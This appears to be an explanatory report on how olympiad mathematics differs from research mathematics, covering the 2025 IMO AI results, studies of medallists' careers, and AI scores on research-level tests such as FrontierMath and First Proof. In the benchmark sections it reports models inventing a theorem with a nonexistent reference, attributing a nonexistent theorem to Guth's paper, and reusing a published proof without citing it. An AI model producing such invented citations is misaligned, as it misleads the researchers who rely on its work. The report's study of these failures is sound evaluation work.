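# Competition problem solving and research mathematics: how far apart they are for people and for AI

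## How does a research problem differ from a competition problem?

A competition problem in mathematics is short and fully stated. It has a known solution, and the setters expect a good contestant to find one within hours using a fixed set of methods. When work on a research problem begins, nobody knows the answer, how hard the problem is, or which methods it will require.

The difference between competition and research problems became a practical question in July 2025, when AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for school students. Many mathematicians responded that success on olympiad problems is little evidence of research ability. Since then AI systems have solved famous open problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) includes among them the Riemann hypothesis,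 an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 with the company's model Claude. The same system can evidently be good at both contest problems and open ones. It is less clear which other research abilities come with these, and investigating that requires a fairly exact idea of what a contest demands.

### The olympiad, and one of its problems

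Seven countries took part in the first International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), in Romania in 1959. According to the IMO, more than 110 do now, each with up to six contestants who are under 20 and have not started university. Contestants get three problems and four and a half hours on each of two consecutive days. The problems come from school-level algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), and every solution needs a complete proof. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. About half the contestants win medals, in a ratio of roughly one gold to two silvers to three bronzes.

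Before contestants see an IMO problem, other people have solved it and agreed how much a partial solution is worth. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, each country except the host may propose up to six problems and must send solutions with them. The proposals should be new and stay within pre-university mathematics. A committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and the jury, which consists mainly of the team leaders, picks six problems from it and approves a marking scheme before the exam. The numbering also gives contestants a clue to difficulty, since the planned order from easiest to hardest is 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6.

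Here is Problem 1 from the 2025 IMO, slightly reworded. A line in the plane is sunny if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. For a given whole number n ≥ 3, the points (a, b) where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b ≤ n + 1 form a triangle with n points along each side. For which numbers k can n different lines cover all these points, with exactly k of the lines sunny?

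The solution in Chen's *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (2025) takes about half a page. A line is called long if it runs along a side of the triangle, and long lines are never sunny. The three sides contain 3(n − 1) points in total, and a line that isn't long meets at most two of them. If none of the n lines were long, they would cover at most 2n of these points, which is fewer than 3(n − 1) when n ≥ 4. So for n ≥ 4 at least one line must be long. Removing it and the points on it leaves the same problem with n − 1 in place of n and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this until n = 3 leaves six points and three lines, few enough to check by hand, and the answer is 0, 1 or 3.

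The tools are counting and induction, which every trained contestant has used many times. The hard part is thinking to count the sides. The contestant never has to wonder whether the question has a tidy answer or needs a theory that nobody has invented yet.

### A question from 1946

In *On Sets of Distances of n Points* (1946), Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be the same distance apart. A good contestant would understand the question at once, but Erdős could prove only a lower and an upper bound. A square grid gives slightly more than n such pairs. The count exceeds n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c, and the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. He also proved that no arrangement gives more than n^(3/2) pairs, which is a thousand times n when n is a million. Erdős wrote, without giving an argument, that it "seems likely" that the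 maximum is close to the lower bound, below n^(1+ε) for any ε > 0 once n is large enough.

Erdős's unit distance conjecture stood for eighty years, until an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026 with methods from algebraic number theory, a field the question doesn't mention. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three mathematicians lowered the upper bound to n^(4/3) in 1984, and that nobody has lowered it further. Erdős offered $300 and later $500 for a proof or a disproof. Most experts believed the conjecture, and Thomas Bloom thinks that most of the human effort therefore went into trying to prove it.

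W. T. Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, admits that he never thought of trying to disprove it. He treats "look for a counterexample" as a hint containing one bit of information, though it was worth more than one bit here because the experts strongly expected there to be none. Many olympiad problems give contestants this kind of hint by starting their final sentence with "Prove that", which tells them the statement is true.

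### Five differences

Liu, a Stanford mathematician who also builds AI systems for proving theorems, thinks the old comparison of mathematics to chess fits competitions reasonably well. Competitions have a fixed syllabus, every problem has a solution, and there is a large archive of past problems to train on. He lists five ways research differs. The list is based on experience rather than measurement, and its items overlap, but it is specific enough for others to dispute.

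The first difference he lists is open scope. A researcher has no fixed set of moves and no guarantee that a solution exists or that existing methods can reach it. Some problems have no solution in the usual sense. For example, the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Erdős's question was a milder case, since it had an answer, but not the one people were looking for.

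Then there is the transfer of methods. Techniques behind old contest problems work again on new ones, whereas a technique that settled one research problem often fails on the next. Erdős's paper contains a good example, because it also asks a sister question: how few different distances can n points determine? Larry Guth and Nets Katz all but settled that one, with tools so new to the field that many other problems fell to them too, yet the unit-distance question held out. I would be wrong to conclude

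 that old methods never carry over, though. Bloom describes the eventual counterexample as a natural, if highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's own grid. Methods do carry over sometimes, and the trouble is that nobody can tell in advance when they will.

Research problems take longer than competition problems, and this is the easiest difference to quantify. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, whose announcement appears in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, ranked four sets of test problems by the time top human solvers need: about 0.1 minutes for grade-school word problems, 1 minute and 10 minutes for two harder sets, and 100 minutes for the IMO. Three more tenfold increases give 100,000 minutes, or nearly 1,700 hours, which is about a working year. Many research problems take longer than that. Errors also waste more work in a long problem, because everything that relies on a false lemma (an intermediate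 statement on the way to a larger theorem) is lost.

Liu uses "sparse reward" to mean that a researcher gets little reliable feedback along the way. The term comes from machine learning, where a reward is the score a system learns from. Olympiad graders give points for partial progress under an agreed scheme. In research, it is hard to tell whether a partial result will be useful, and it can be hard to confirm that a long proof is correct even once it is finished.

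The last difference is that the written record of research is noisy. Published papers contain errors, and they present the finished proof without the failed attempts or the intuition behind it. Olympiad solutions, including Chen's half page, also leave out the failed attempts, so this is partly a difference of degree. A reader can guess how someone found a half-page proof much more easily than a hundred-page one. But the record contains no solutions to problems at the research frontier, which are by definition unsolved.

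How much these differences matter varies by field. Liu describes combinatorics as heavy on technique, the Langlands program (a web of conjectures linking number theory with other areas) as heavy on theory, and low-dimensional topology as heavy on visual intuition. Combinatorics is presumably closest to the olympiad, and the two do overlap. In January 2026 the model GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems from a list of Erdős's open questions, and one of them, number 397, turned out to be a problem from China's 2012 selection test for the IMO team.

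### Which parts of research a contest tests

Liu also divides research into a loop of six stages: discovery (noticing a phenomenon and proposing a conjecture), problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. The IMO tests problem solving thoroughly. It tests verification only in that contestants must catch their own mistakes, and communication only in that markers look for proofs that are clear as well as correct.

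In a competition, the people who propose the problems make the discoveries. Chen remarks that sunny lines are not really important to Problem 1, because the argument classifies every way of covering the triangle with n lines, and the number of sunny lines follows from that classification. Contestants can get full marks without understanding this, but in research it may be what colleagues most want to know. Ju and Dong (2026) write in *AI for Mathematics* that the true value of a proof lies in the insights and tools it offers the rest of mathematics. Competition problems also differ in application, since no one needs the answer to Problem 1 for other work.

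### The results of July 2025

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and writes by doing this repeatedly. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop with tools such as search, code and a proof checker. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions and coordinates several copies of it. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, and it need not involve AI. Lean is the most important one for this report, and its users maintain a shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib.

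In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six IMO problems and scored 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal level. Human experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the systems then needed two to three days of computation. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a year later a version of the reasoning model Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. It read the official problems and wrote ordinary prose proofs within the contest's time limit. IMO coordinators graded the proofs by the criteria they used for students.

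OpenAI's experimental reasoning model got the same score, also within the time limit and without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists, not the IMO, graded its proofs. According to Scientific American, 35 was the lowest score that earned a gold medal, and 26 of the 630 students scored higher.

The IMO vouched for the answers it graded but not for how DeepMind's system produced them. DeepMind had given its model a collection of good solutions and some general hints on olympiad problems. The results also depended partly on luck in which problems were set. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were easy to medium by Chen's ratings, while Problem 6, which no system solved, was one of only three since 2000 that he rated "brutal". Epoch AI saw the advance mainly in reliability, because the models had a single submission and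 left no logical gaps. On Problem 1 they reached the right answer awkwardly, using paragraphs of algebra for a step where Chen needs one sentence to remove a line.

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, argued in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that comparing AI models with students is unfair, since models often generate many solutions and submit the best, as if several contestants had worked separately and then conferred. Her larger point was that a frontier research problem can take nine years rather than nine hours. She also found chatbots reliable on standard topics but subtly wrong on new ones, and every model she had asked made the same mistake about her own field. She quoted Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who recalled arriving at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and being "in no position to help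 any of the research mathematicians there."

Buzzard's comparison works well for people but less well for machines. A new undergraduate lacks both research skill and years of reading, while a language model has already been trained on much of the literature.

In a comment that Simon Willison reposted on his blog, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto listed the obstacles he suspected: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He said some of them might soon be overcome. Sixteen months later, most of them reappeared in Liu's five differences, in the same notes that record the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The obstacles may well be real, but they don't rule out solving a famous problem.

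Other sceptics pointed to the careers of medallists. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, observed that many top mathematicians did well in such contests, many did not, and plenty of top scorers became competent but not stellar mathematicians. Riehl's own career is an example. She tried out for the American IMO team in her last year of school and missed the cut, but became a professor of mathematics.

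## Do olympiad medallists go on to do better research?

On the best data available, medallists do better research on average, and the gap is widest for the rarest honours. Single careers like Riehl's can't settle the question.

### The participants of 1981 to 2000

The main study is *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), by the economists Agarwal and Gaule. They looked up all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000 in a database of mathematics doctorates and in MathSciNet, an index of mathematical publications and citations. They also checked who had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, where being invited to speak is an honour, and who had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize for mathematicians under 40. About 22% of the participants had earned a doctorate in mathematics, around 1% had spoken at a congress, and 0.2% had won a Fields Medal.

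After controlling for country and olympiad year, each extra point out of 42 was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. It was also associated with a 0.1-percentage-point higher chance of a congress talk and a 0.03-percentage-point higher chance of a Fields Medal. Both are rare among participants, so ten extra points, which add about one percentage point to the chance of a congress talk, roughly double the average participant's chance.

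In their online appendix, Agarwal and Gaule separate the two hard problems, 3 and 6, from the other four. An extra point on the hard problems was associated with about 1.8 times as large a difference in publications and citations as an extra point on the others. For Fields Medals the ratio was more than three, but that estimate is rough because there are so few Fields medallists.

The publication figures cover everyone who competed, including the many who left mathematics and published nothing in it. High scorers are more likely to become professional mathematicians, which alone would give them more publications on average. Comparing only people with mathematics doctorates comes closer to answering the question. Agarwal and Gaule compared 145 gold medallists who had doctorates with 9,049 graduates of ten leading mathematics departments. The gold medallists published more, were cited more,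 and won Fields Medals at fifty times the rate.

The figure of fifty is imprecise because 0.2% of 4,710 is only about nine people. One or two medals more or fewer would change it considerably, though it would still be large. Even so, the score is a poor guide to any one person. Together with country and year, it accounts for about 14% of the variation in publications and 2% of the variation in congress talks, though rare yes-or-no outcomes like congress talks tend to give low figures.

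### Does the medal itself help?

A gold medal strengthens a university application and may greatly increase a teenager's confidence. If olympiad success led to research success in these ways, the score would be weak evidence of mathematical ability.

Agarwal and Gaule used the medal cut-offs to test whether winning a medal itself helps a contestant's career. In 2000, for example, 30 points earned gold, 21 silver and 11 bronze. Contestants don't know the cut-offs while they work, and someone with 29 points is hardly a worse mathematician than someone with 30. So if the medal itself helps, contestants just above a cut-off should have noticeably better careers than those just below it.

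They found no jump. When they pooled the three cut-offs, people just above one were 1.4 percentage points more likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than people just below, with a standard error of 2.5 points and an average rate of 28%. The difference in publications was about 1%, with a standard error of 7%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a better medal adds at most about six percentage points to the chance of a doctorate and about a sixth to publications. That rules out a large effect but not a modest one. The test has almost no power for gold alone, because it rests on 352 people and the standard error for doctorates is nearly 16 points. Doctorates were 11 points less common just above the line for bronze alone, which is more likely to be chance than a sign that bronze medals discourage people from mathematics.

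Chen, who coaches olympiad students, wrote in *A few shockingly linear graphs* (2018) that the result surprised him. He added that these contestants competed before the internet changed olympiad training, and he wasn't sure whether the effect would be larger or smaller for later contestants.

The test can't detect other ways in which contests might shape a career. Everyone in it had trained for and competed at the IMO, so it can't measure the value of the training or of the friendships made along the way. It also doesn't separate inborn ability from practice, and isn't meant to. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean problem-solving capacity in the teenage years, whatever its source. A contestant's ranking among their peers may also affect their career. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *1980 math olympiad program now* (2015), recalls that his mediocre showing in the American training group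 "pushed me to a new view of where I was heading in life."

### Who stays in mathematics

Many medallists choose careers other than research. Of the 2,272 medallists in Agarwal and Gaule's data, 24% worked in academic mathematics, about 12% in other academic fields and 18% in industry. The rest had no online profile. Yuret (2024), in *Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists*, searched the internet for 2,785 medallists from 1986 to 2005. Most had studied mathematics, and about half ended up working abroad. More than three-quarters of the jobs outside universities were in software, economics or finance.

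Such jobs may have become more attractive since. *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up*, a blogger's count that draws partly on Yuret's data, puts the share of gold medallists taking a doctorate at 75–95% in the late 1990s and 60–80% in the early 2010s.

Jung and Lee (2022), in *What are the educational and career experiences of former Australian Olympians*, asked fifteen former contestants about their choices. Seven had taken mathematics doctorates, and five worked in universities. Those who had left cited doubts about their own ability, the effort and long timescales of research, and a feeling that they didn't fit in. They also tended to want immediate results that other people could see. The researchers said their problems were larger and more complex than before, and that they now had to invent problems as well as solve them. The sample is small, but the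 reasons for leaving are informative because a two-day exam gives little indication of whether someone will tolerate working on a question that stays open for years.

Participants' later careers also vary with their home country's income and, it seems, their gender. Agarwal and Gaule found that participants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications, and receive 56% fewer citations, than participants from rich countries with the same score. By their estimates, a difference of 12 or 13 points in score goes with a publication gap of the same size. In 2000, silver and gold were fewer points apart than that. Yuret also found that academic performance depended on the home country's income, but the chance of becoming an academic mathematician didn't. *Career Paths of European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) Medalists* matched girls who had won medals with boys who had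 competed at the IMO, and found the girls less likely to choose mathematics at university.

The link between rank and career may also weaken with age. *Young Math Talents in the U.S.* (Lyu, 2025) compared award winners in the American national olympiad for school students with those in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. Gold medallists in the school olympiad were more likely than students with honourable mentions to take higher degrees and stay in academia. Among Putnam winners, rank made no significant difference. Most of them may already have chosen their careers, or differences in rank among such strong contestants may be mainly due to chance.

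### Prizes, read in both directions

Another approach is to start with successful scientists and look back. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) listed 2,125 people who had won any of 126 scientific awards between 2010 and 2023, and checked who had competed in the international school olympiads in mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics or biology. A new version from September 2025 (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) gave considerably higher figures.

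| | 2024 draft | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of science prizes won by olympiad medallists | 5% | 10% |
| Medallists' rate of winning, relative to graduates of top universities | 10 times | 20 times |
| IMO gold medallists who win a prize | about 1 in 50 | 3 in 100 |
| IMO gold medallists' rate, relative to MIT alumni | 40 times | 60 times |

The later figures should replace the earlier ones. The new summary doesn't explain the increase, but the draft counted "major" prizes and the revision counts the "most prestigious" ones, which may be a shorter and more selective list. If so, the increase fits the pattern in the Fields Medal data, where medallists' lead grew with the rarity of the honour. The two columns would then measure somewhat different things, and the increase would reflect that difference rather than greater success by medallists in the ten months between them.

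An IMO gold medal doesn't reliably predict a great mathematical career, and many great mathematicians never won one. The draft's exact figure is that 1 in 56 gold medallists wins a major prize. IMO participants won 12.6% of the mathematics prizes, so about seven in eight went to people who had never competed there.

The medal is still a strong predictor, because major prizes are so rare. About 1 in 4,150 undergraduates from ten leading universities wins one, and gold medallists are about 75 times as likely to. Even at the newer rate of 3 in 100, only about two of the 72 gold medallists listed for 2025 in the IMO's *Results* would win a major prize.

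People confuse the two directions outside mathematics as well. An online discussion of the review *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* quotes its finding that the world's top ten youth chess players and the later adult top ten are nearly 90% different people. If even a tenth of the adult elite comes from so small a group of children, early success is a very strong sign of later success, though the finding can sound like bad news for prodigies.

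The 12.6% figure for mathematics is probably too low as a guide to the present, since many prize winners were at school when the IMO was small or when their country didn't take part (the United States joined in 1974 and China in 1985). Two of the four Fields medallists of 2026 had won IMO gold, according to the IMO's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026). But four people is a very small sample, and the Fields Medal's age limit of 40 favours early starters.

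The factor of 75 is probably too high. The university group includes students who never meant to become scientists. It also includes people who enrolled as late as 2009, while the olympiad group ends with the contestants of 2003, so the university graduates have had less time to win anything.

Doing well in other school olympiads is a much weaker sign of later research success. Chemistry contestants had won one prize and biology contestants none, although the biology olympiad began only in 1990. IMO participants had won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than either physics or informatics contestants had won in all fields, including their own. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems may test a kind of reasoning that is useful across science. They also suggest that mathematics contests may simply draw on a larger pool of children, because they need only pen and paper.

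### What mathematicians say about contests

Many leading mathematicians have warned against reading much into contests. A post on the forum LessWrong, *great mathematicians on math competitions and genius*, collects some of their remarks. The Fields medallist William Thurston said that quickness is only one of the qualities that help in mathematics. Gowers wrote that slow thinkers often make deeper contributions than fast ones. Israel Gelfand said, "You have to be fast only to catch fleas." Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, explained in a lecture at the 2001 IMO how contests differ from mathematical practice.

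These remarks are compatible with the statistics. Their point is that speed isn't necessary for good research, and Agarwal and Gaule also say that success at the IMO isn't necessary for success in mathematics. One commenter on the post added that people who give motivational speeches have reasons to reassure weak contestants and aren't trying to estimate a correlation.

But the same commenter also claimed that picking the best olympiad performers would probably be enough to get a group of 100 children with at least one future Fields Medallist. The arithmetic supports this for major prizes in general. If each gold medallist has a 3% chance of winning one, independently of the others, a group of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one winner. The post's author replied that great mathematicians with a record as advisers would predict better after talking with each student for a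 few hours. That may be true, but nobody in the exchange had data on it.

Some careers suggest that contests also help to make mathematicians. Maryam Mirzakhani did so badly in mathematics at middle school that she tore up a test paper (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026, *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*). Iran then started olympiad camps and university workshops for gifted students. She won IMO gold in 1994 and 1995, the second time with a perfect score, and the Fields Medal in 2014. Many of the Australians Jung and Lee interviewed valued the olympiad programme for its mentors and like-minded company.

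### Does the correlation carry over to machines?

People with high olympiad scores tend to have other advantages in research. They probably have high general ability, which The Economist's *How and why to search for young Einsteins* (2018) describes as the ability to reason, plan, solve problems and think abstractly. They also tend to like mathematics, since few teenagers would otherwise spend years on olympiad problems. And they often go on to have a good university and a good supervisor. An AI system could reach the same score without these advantages, in which case we could infer little about its research ability from the correlation between scores and research success in people.

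Even in people, training can raise a contest score without improving all the abilities that usually go with a high score. In the study where they tell Mirzakhani's story, Agarwal and Gaule randomly assigned 620 gifted students in 44 countries either to an 18-week online course in combinatorics or to independent study with equivalent materials. Among the 39 students who later competed at the IMO, those assigned to the course did better on the combinatorics problems but no better on the others. This is a small group, and there was no particular reason to expect a combinatorics course to improve anyone's geometry. But the students' total scores rose because they had learned one subject, and the difference between a typical gold medallist and a typical bronze medallist is presumably larger than that. A developer who trains a model on a large archive of contest problems may be doing something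 similar on a much bigger scale.

Contestants from poorer countries go on to achieve less in research than contestants from rich countries with the same IMO score. Agarwal and Gaule consider whether contestants from poorer countries train harder for the IMO and so have less underlying ability at a given score. They have doubts about this, because rich countries have better training camps, and worse universities or a lack of money could explain the gap just as well. Whichever explanation is right, the gap is another reason not to assume that a correlation measured in one group holds in another, especially for language models, which differ from human contestants far more than contestants from different countries differ from each other.

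The human studies link a score at about age 18 to work done over the following decades. Among the participants who earned mathematics doctorates, 90% had done so within 13 years of their last IMO, so even the successful ones often needed many years of further training, as Buzzard did after his gold medal. The correlation therefore predicts who will become a good researcher after such training, rather than who can do research now. A released model doesn't improve in this way unless its developer trains it further, although its successor may be much better.

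A model's contest skill may still be useful for research. Research includes solving problems, and a system that can find and write out a correct proof of something new to it has an ability that researchers need. That ability could transfer to research even if the system lacks a medallist's curiosity or upbringing.

In AI systems, too, olympiad scores and research ability may have a common cause. The medal-level systems of 2024 were specialised, but those of 2025 were reasoning models. If scores rose because the systems had become better at reasoning in general, their research ability should have risen too. It need not have if the gains came from training on olympiad solutions. DeepMind's model had been given help with both general reasoning and olympiad solutions, so we can't tell from its medal which explanation is right.

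OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture ten months later is evidence for general reasoning, but a later model produced it, and other improvements made in the meantime could explain the result. A cleaner test would be to check whether models with similar olympiad scores also do similarly well on research problems.

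## How do olympiad-level models score on research-level tests?

By spring 2026, the best AI models scored close to perfect on olympiad problems. On research-level questions, models of roughly the same generation scored from 6% to 74%, depending on the test. Newer models have since scored much higher on the tests they were given.

### Tests that ask for an answer

Most research-level tests ask for a number or a formula, because a program can check the answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such test, with questions from recent papers, run by MathArena, an evaluation platform based at ETH Zurich. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 74% on this test without search or code. The model scored 98% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write full proofs.

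In *Riemann-Bench*, Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026) at the data company Surge AI reported a much wider gap in April. They collected 25 private problems from professors, graduate students and IMO medallists with doctorates. The problems often took their authors weeks. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, with web search and a programming environment. The two best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were right in 6% of attempts, although these models or close variants had near-perfect scores on the AIME, an American school contest, and gold-level scores on IMO problems. In one failed attempt, a model invented a theorem, credited it to a nonexistent reference and used it to calculate an answer that was far off.

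Garre and colleagues concluded that research mathematics was still largely beyond the models. But low scores on such tests can rise quickly, as they did on FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems from the research group Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In 2024 the best models solved under 2% of the collection. Earlier in 2026, a Google system reached 48% on Tier 4, the hardest part, which now has 43 problems. OpenAI's announcement of 3 September, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the new model's score as 98%. OpenAI supports FrontierMath and so has an interest in the results, but Epoch AI agrees that Tier 4 is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), reported this on 12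 September, when Astra had just solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved.

Scores on a set of 100 questions from 49 mathematicians rose almost as fast. Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues collected the questions for *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) between April and mid-May 2026, mostly at a three-day workshop. The questions build on published research, and each has a single answer that is hard to guess. In May, with one attempt per question, GPT-5.5 solved 44, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 13. Ten models together left 41 unsolved. Further attempts, some by stronger models, cut that number to 16 and then, in June, to two. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 with one attempt per question, and only one question remains unsolved by any model.

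The May results also show that contest scores were by then a poor guide to which model was better at research questions. All three models came from developers whose systems had mastered school contests, yet GPT-5.5 solved about three times as many questions as either of the others. Part of that gap came from the settings, since Stump and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at its highest effort and the other two below theirs to avoid timeouts. But when each model had 20 attempts, GPT-5.5 still solved 75 questions, compared with 44 for Claude and 40 for Gemini.

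### First Proof

Mathematicians publish proofs, and a model that gives a right answer may not be able to prove it. First Proof, a project by a group of research mathematicians, therefore tests proofs. In February 2026, *First Proof* (2026) presented ten questions whose answers only their authors knew. The questions were lemmas from the authors' own unreleased papers, with proofs of at most five pages, and anyone had a week to try them.

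Howlett (2026) reported in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the best public models had proved two of the ten problems in the team's own trial beforehand. Outside groups who linked several models together proved one more. An internal OpenAI model produced five proofs that appeared correct, and Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia produced six, though experts disagreed about one of them. Together, AI systems solved perhaps eight problems at least partially.

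Nobody formally graded these proofs. Mathematicians discussed them on a message board, and Mohammed Abouzaid of the First Proof team said that checking them was one of the main difficulties. Models would overstate a published result or make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. The amount of human help was also unclear. Google said there had been none, while OpenAI, in a statement quoted in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, acknowledged "limited human supervision", including suggestions that the model retry promising strategies. So the gap between two problems for public models and five or six for private ones may overstate how much better the private models were.

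For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves. They accepted only public models and harnesses built on them, and gave each system 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help. In June, thirty specialists refereed the anonymous proofs, with two or three assigned to each. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning ones so routine that the referee wouldn't need to check them.

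ProofCouncil, a harness from a team centred on ETH Zurich, passed six of the ten problems. Server errors stopped it from producing anything on Problem 6, which the organisers think it would probably have solved. GPT-5.5 Pro on its own passed five, as did a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles. A Princeton harness built on Gemini 3.1 Pro passed one, but its team says technical faults corrupted the run. Between them, the systems passed seven different problems.

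GPT-5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems, or about $12 each. ProofCouncil cost between $36 and $951 per problem and the UCLA harness between $189 and $757, although both relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. In total, the UCLA harness cost about forty times as much as GPT-5.5 Pro alone and passed the same five problems.

The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether a model could solve it. Larry Guth had needed about two weeks, at a third of his working time, to prove the proposition in Problem 4. No system solved it. GPT-5.5 Pro's attempted proof relied on an equivalent theorem that it attributed to one of Guth's papers, but the paper contains no such theorem. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months on the work that led to Problem 6, including attempts on a larger conjecture. GPT-5.5 Pro solved it at a cost of $11, and all three referees found the proof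 correct and complete. Ranking these two problems by human solving time, the measure Alexander Wei used when OpenAI announced its IMO result, would put them in the wrong order of difficulty for GPT-5.5 Pro.

How close a problem is to published work seems to matter more. Lauren Williams, another organiser, said the unsolved problems tended to be further from the literature in their subject or proof ideas (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Problem 2 was a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had published in 2025. Schwartz thought that someone who didn't know his earlier proof might need years to solve the problem. Three systems solved it by adapting that proof, and two of them didn't cite him.

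The systems also went beyond adapting old proofs. Problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, had taken three specialists four to five weeks. ProofCouncil solved it by a different route and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

First Proof (2026) released the results of a third batch of ten new problems on 14 October 2026. The known proofs were at most 12 pages long. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on Astra, solved nine for $1,888, and every problem was solved by at least one system. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and the writing was still generally weak.

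*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other three scores. The harness MerLean solved four problems. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), it also used Astra, so a harness can do worse than its base model. Anthropic's Siege, built on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three problems and submitted nothing for five others. Leaving those five blank made sense because the organisers now gave negative marks for wrong proofs.

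Humanize, a system built on Kimi K3, solved none of the First Proof problems. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. Another open-weight model, DeepSeekMath-V2, had already reached gold level on the 2025 IMO problems. This isn't a controlled comparison because the models are different, but it suggests that gold-level contest skill isn't enough for First Proof.

Each batch had only ten problems, and the problems were different each time, so the rise from five to seven for OpenAI's plain model could be partly luck. The much larger rise on the Leipzig questions makes it more likely that most of the improvement is real.

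### Why the scores disagree

| Test | Required | Earlier 2026 score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | Proofs | | GPT-5.5: 98% (May) |
| MathArena, recent papers | Final answers | | GPT-5.5: 74% (May) |
| Riemann-Bench | Final answers | | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6: 6% (April) |
| Leipzig questions | Final answers | GPT-5.5: 44% (May) | GPT-6 Astra: 91% (September) |
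| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Final answers | Google system: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 98% (September) |
| First Proof, model without harness | Proofs | GPT-5.5 Pro: 5 of 10 (June) | GPT-6 Astra: 7 of 10 (October) |

Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 and seven out of ten on First Proof within about a month. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can reach a correct final answer by a flawed argument, whereas a single missing step can make a proof fail. On Problem 8 of the second batch, GPT-5.5 Pro wrote clearly and explained the easy material at length, but offered only a vague paragraph and irrelevant citations for the crucial step. Its final answer, "yes", was correct, so it would have received full marks if only the answer had been graded.

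Test designers also look for problems that models get wrong. Stump and colleagues accepted a question only if at most three of five current models answered it correctly. Contributors to First Proof's second batch tried their problems on several strong models beforehand, and the models solved none of the ten problems in the final set. The same method can produce low scores on contest problems. MathArena's Apex set consists of problems from 2025 school competitions that every model in an initial trial had failed. A low score on a research-level test therefore partly reflects how hard its designers searched for difficult problems, and it doesn't measure how often a model can answer the questions that come up in ordinary research.

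Scores also depend heavily on the number of attempts. When Claude Opus 4.7 had 20 attempts at each Leipzig question, 15% of its attempts were correct, but it solved 44% of the questions at least once. Riemann-Bench's 6% is the share of attempts that were correct, so the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 100 attempts may be much higher. Repeated attempts help a mathematician only if there is some way to recognise a correct one, and checking a research proof can take days.

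Tools can matter as much as a new generation of models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 Leipzig questions when it could run code. Without code, it used up its budget on repeated web searches and solved 68.

Some of the official answers were also wrong. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026, so older scores on it aren't strictly comparable with newer ones. Stump and colleagues removed three questions and later corrected four answers. For three of those four, GPT-5.5 Pro had given the correct answer and been marked wrong.

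### What the tests share with contests

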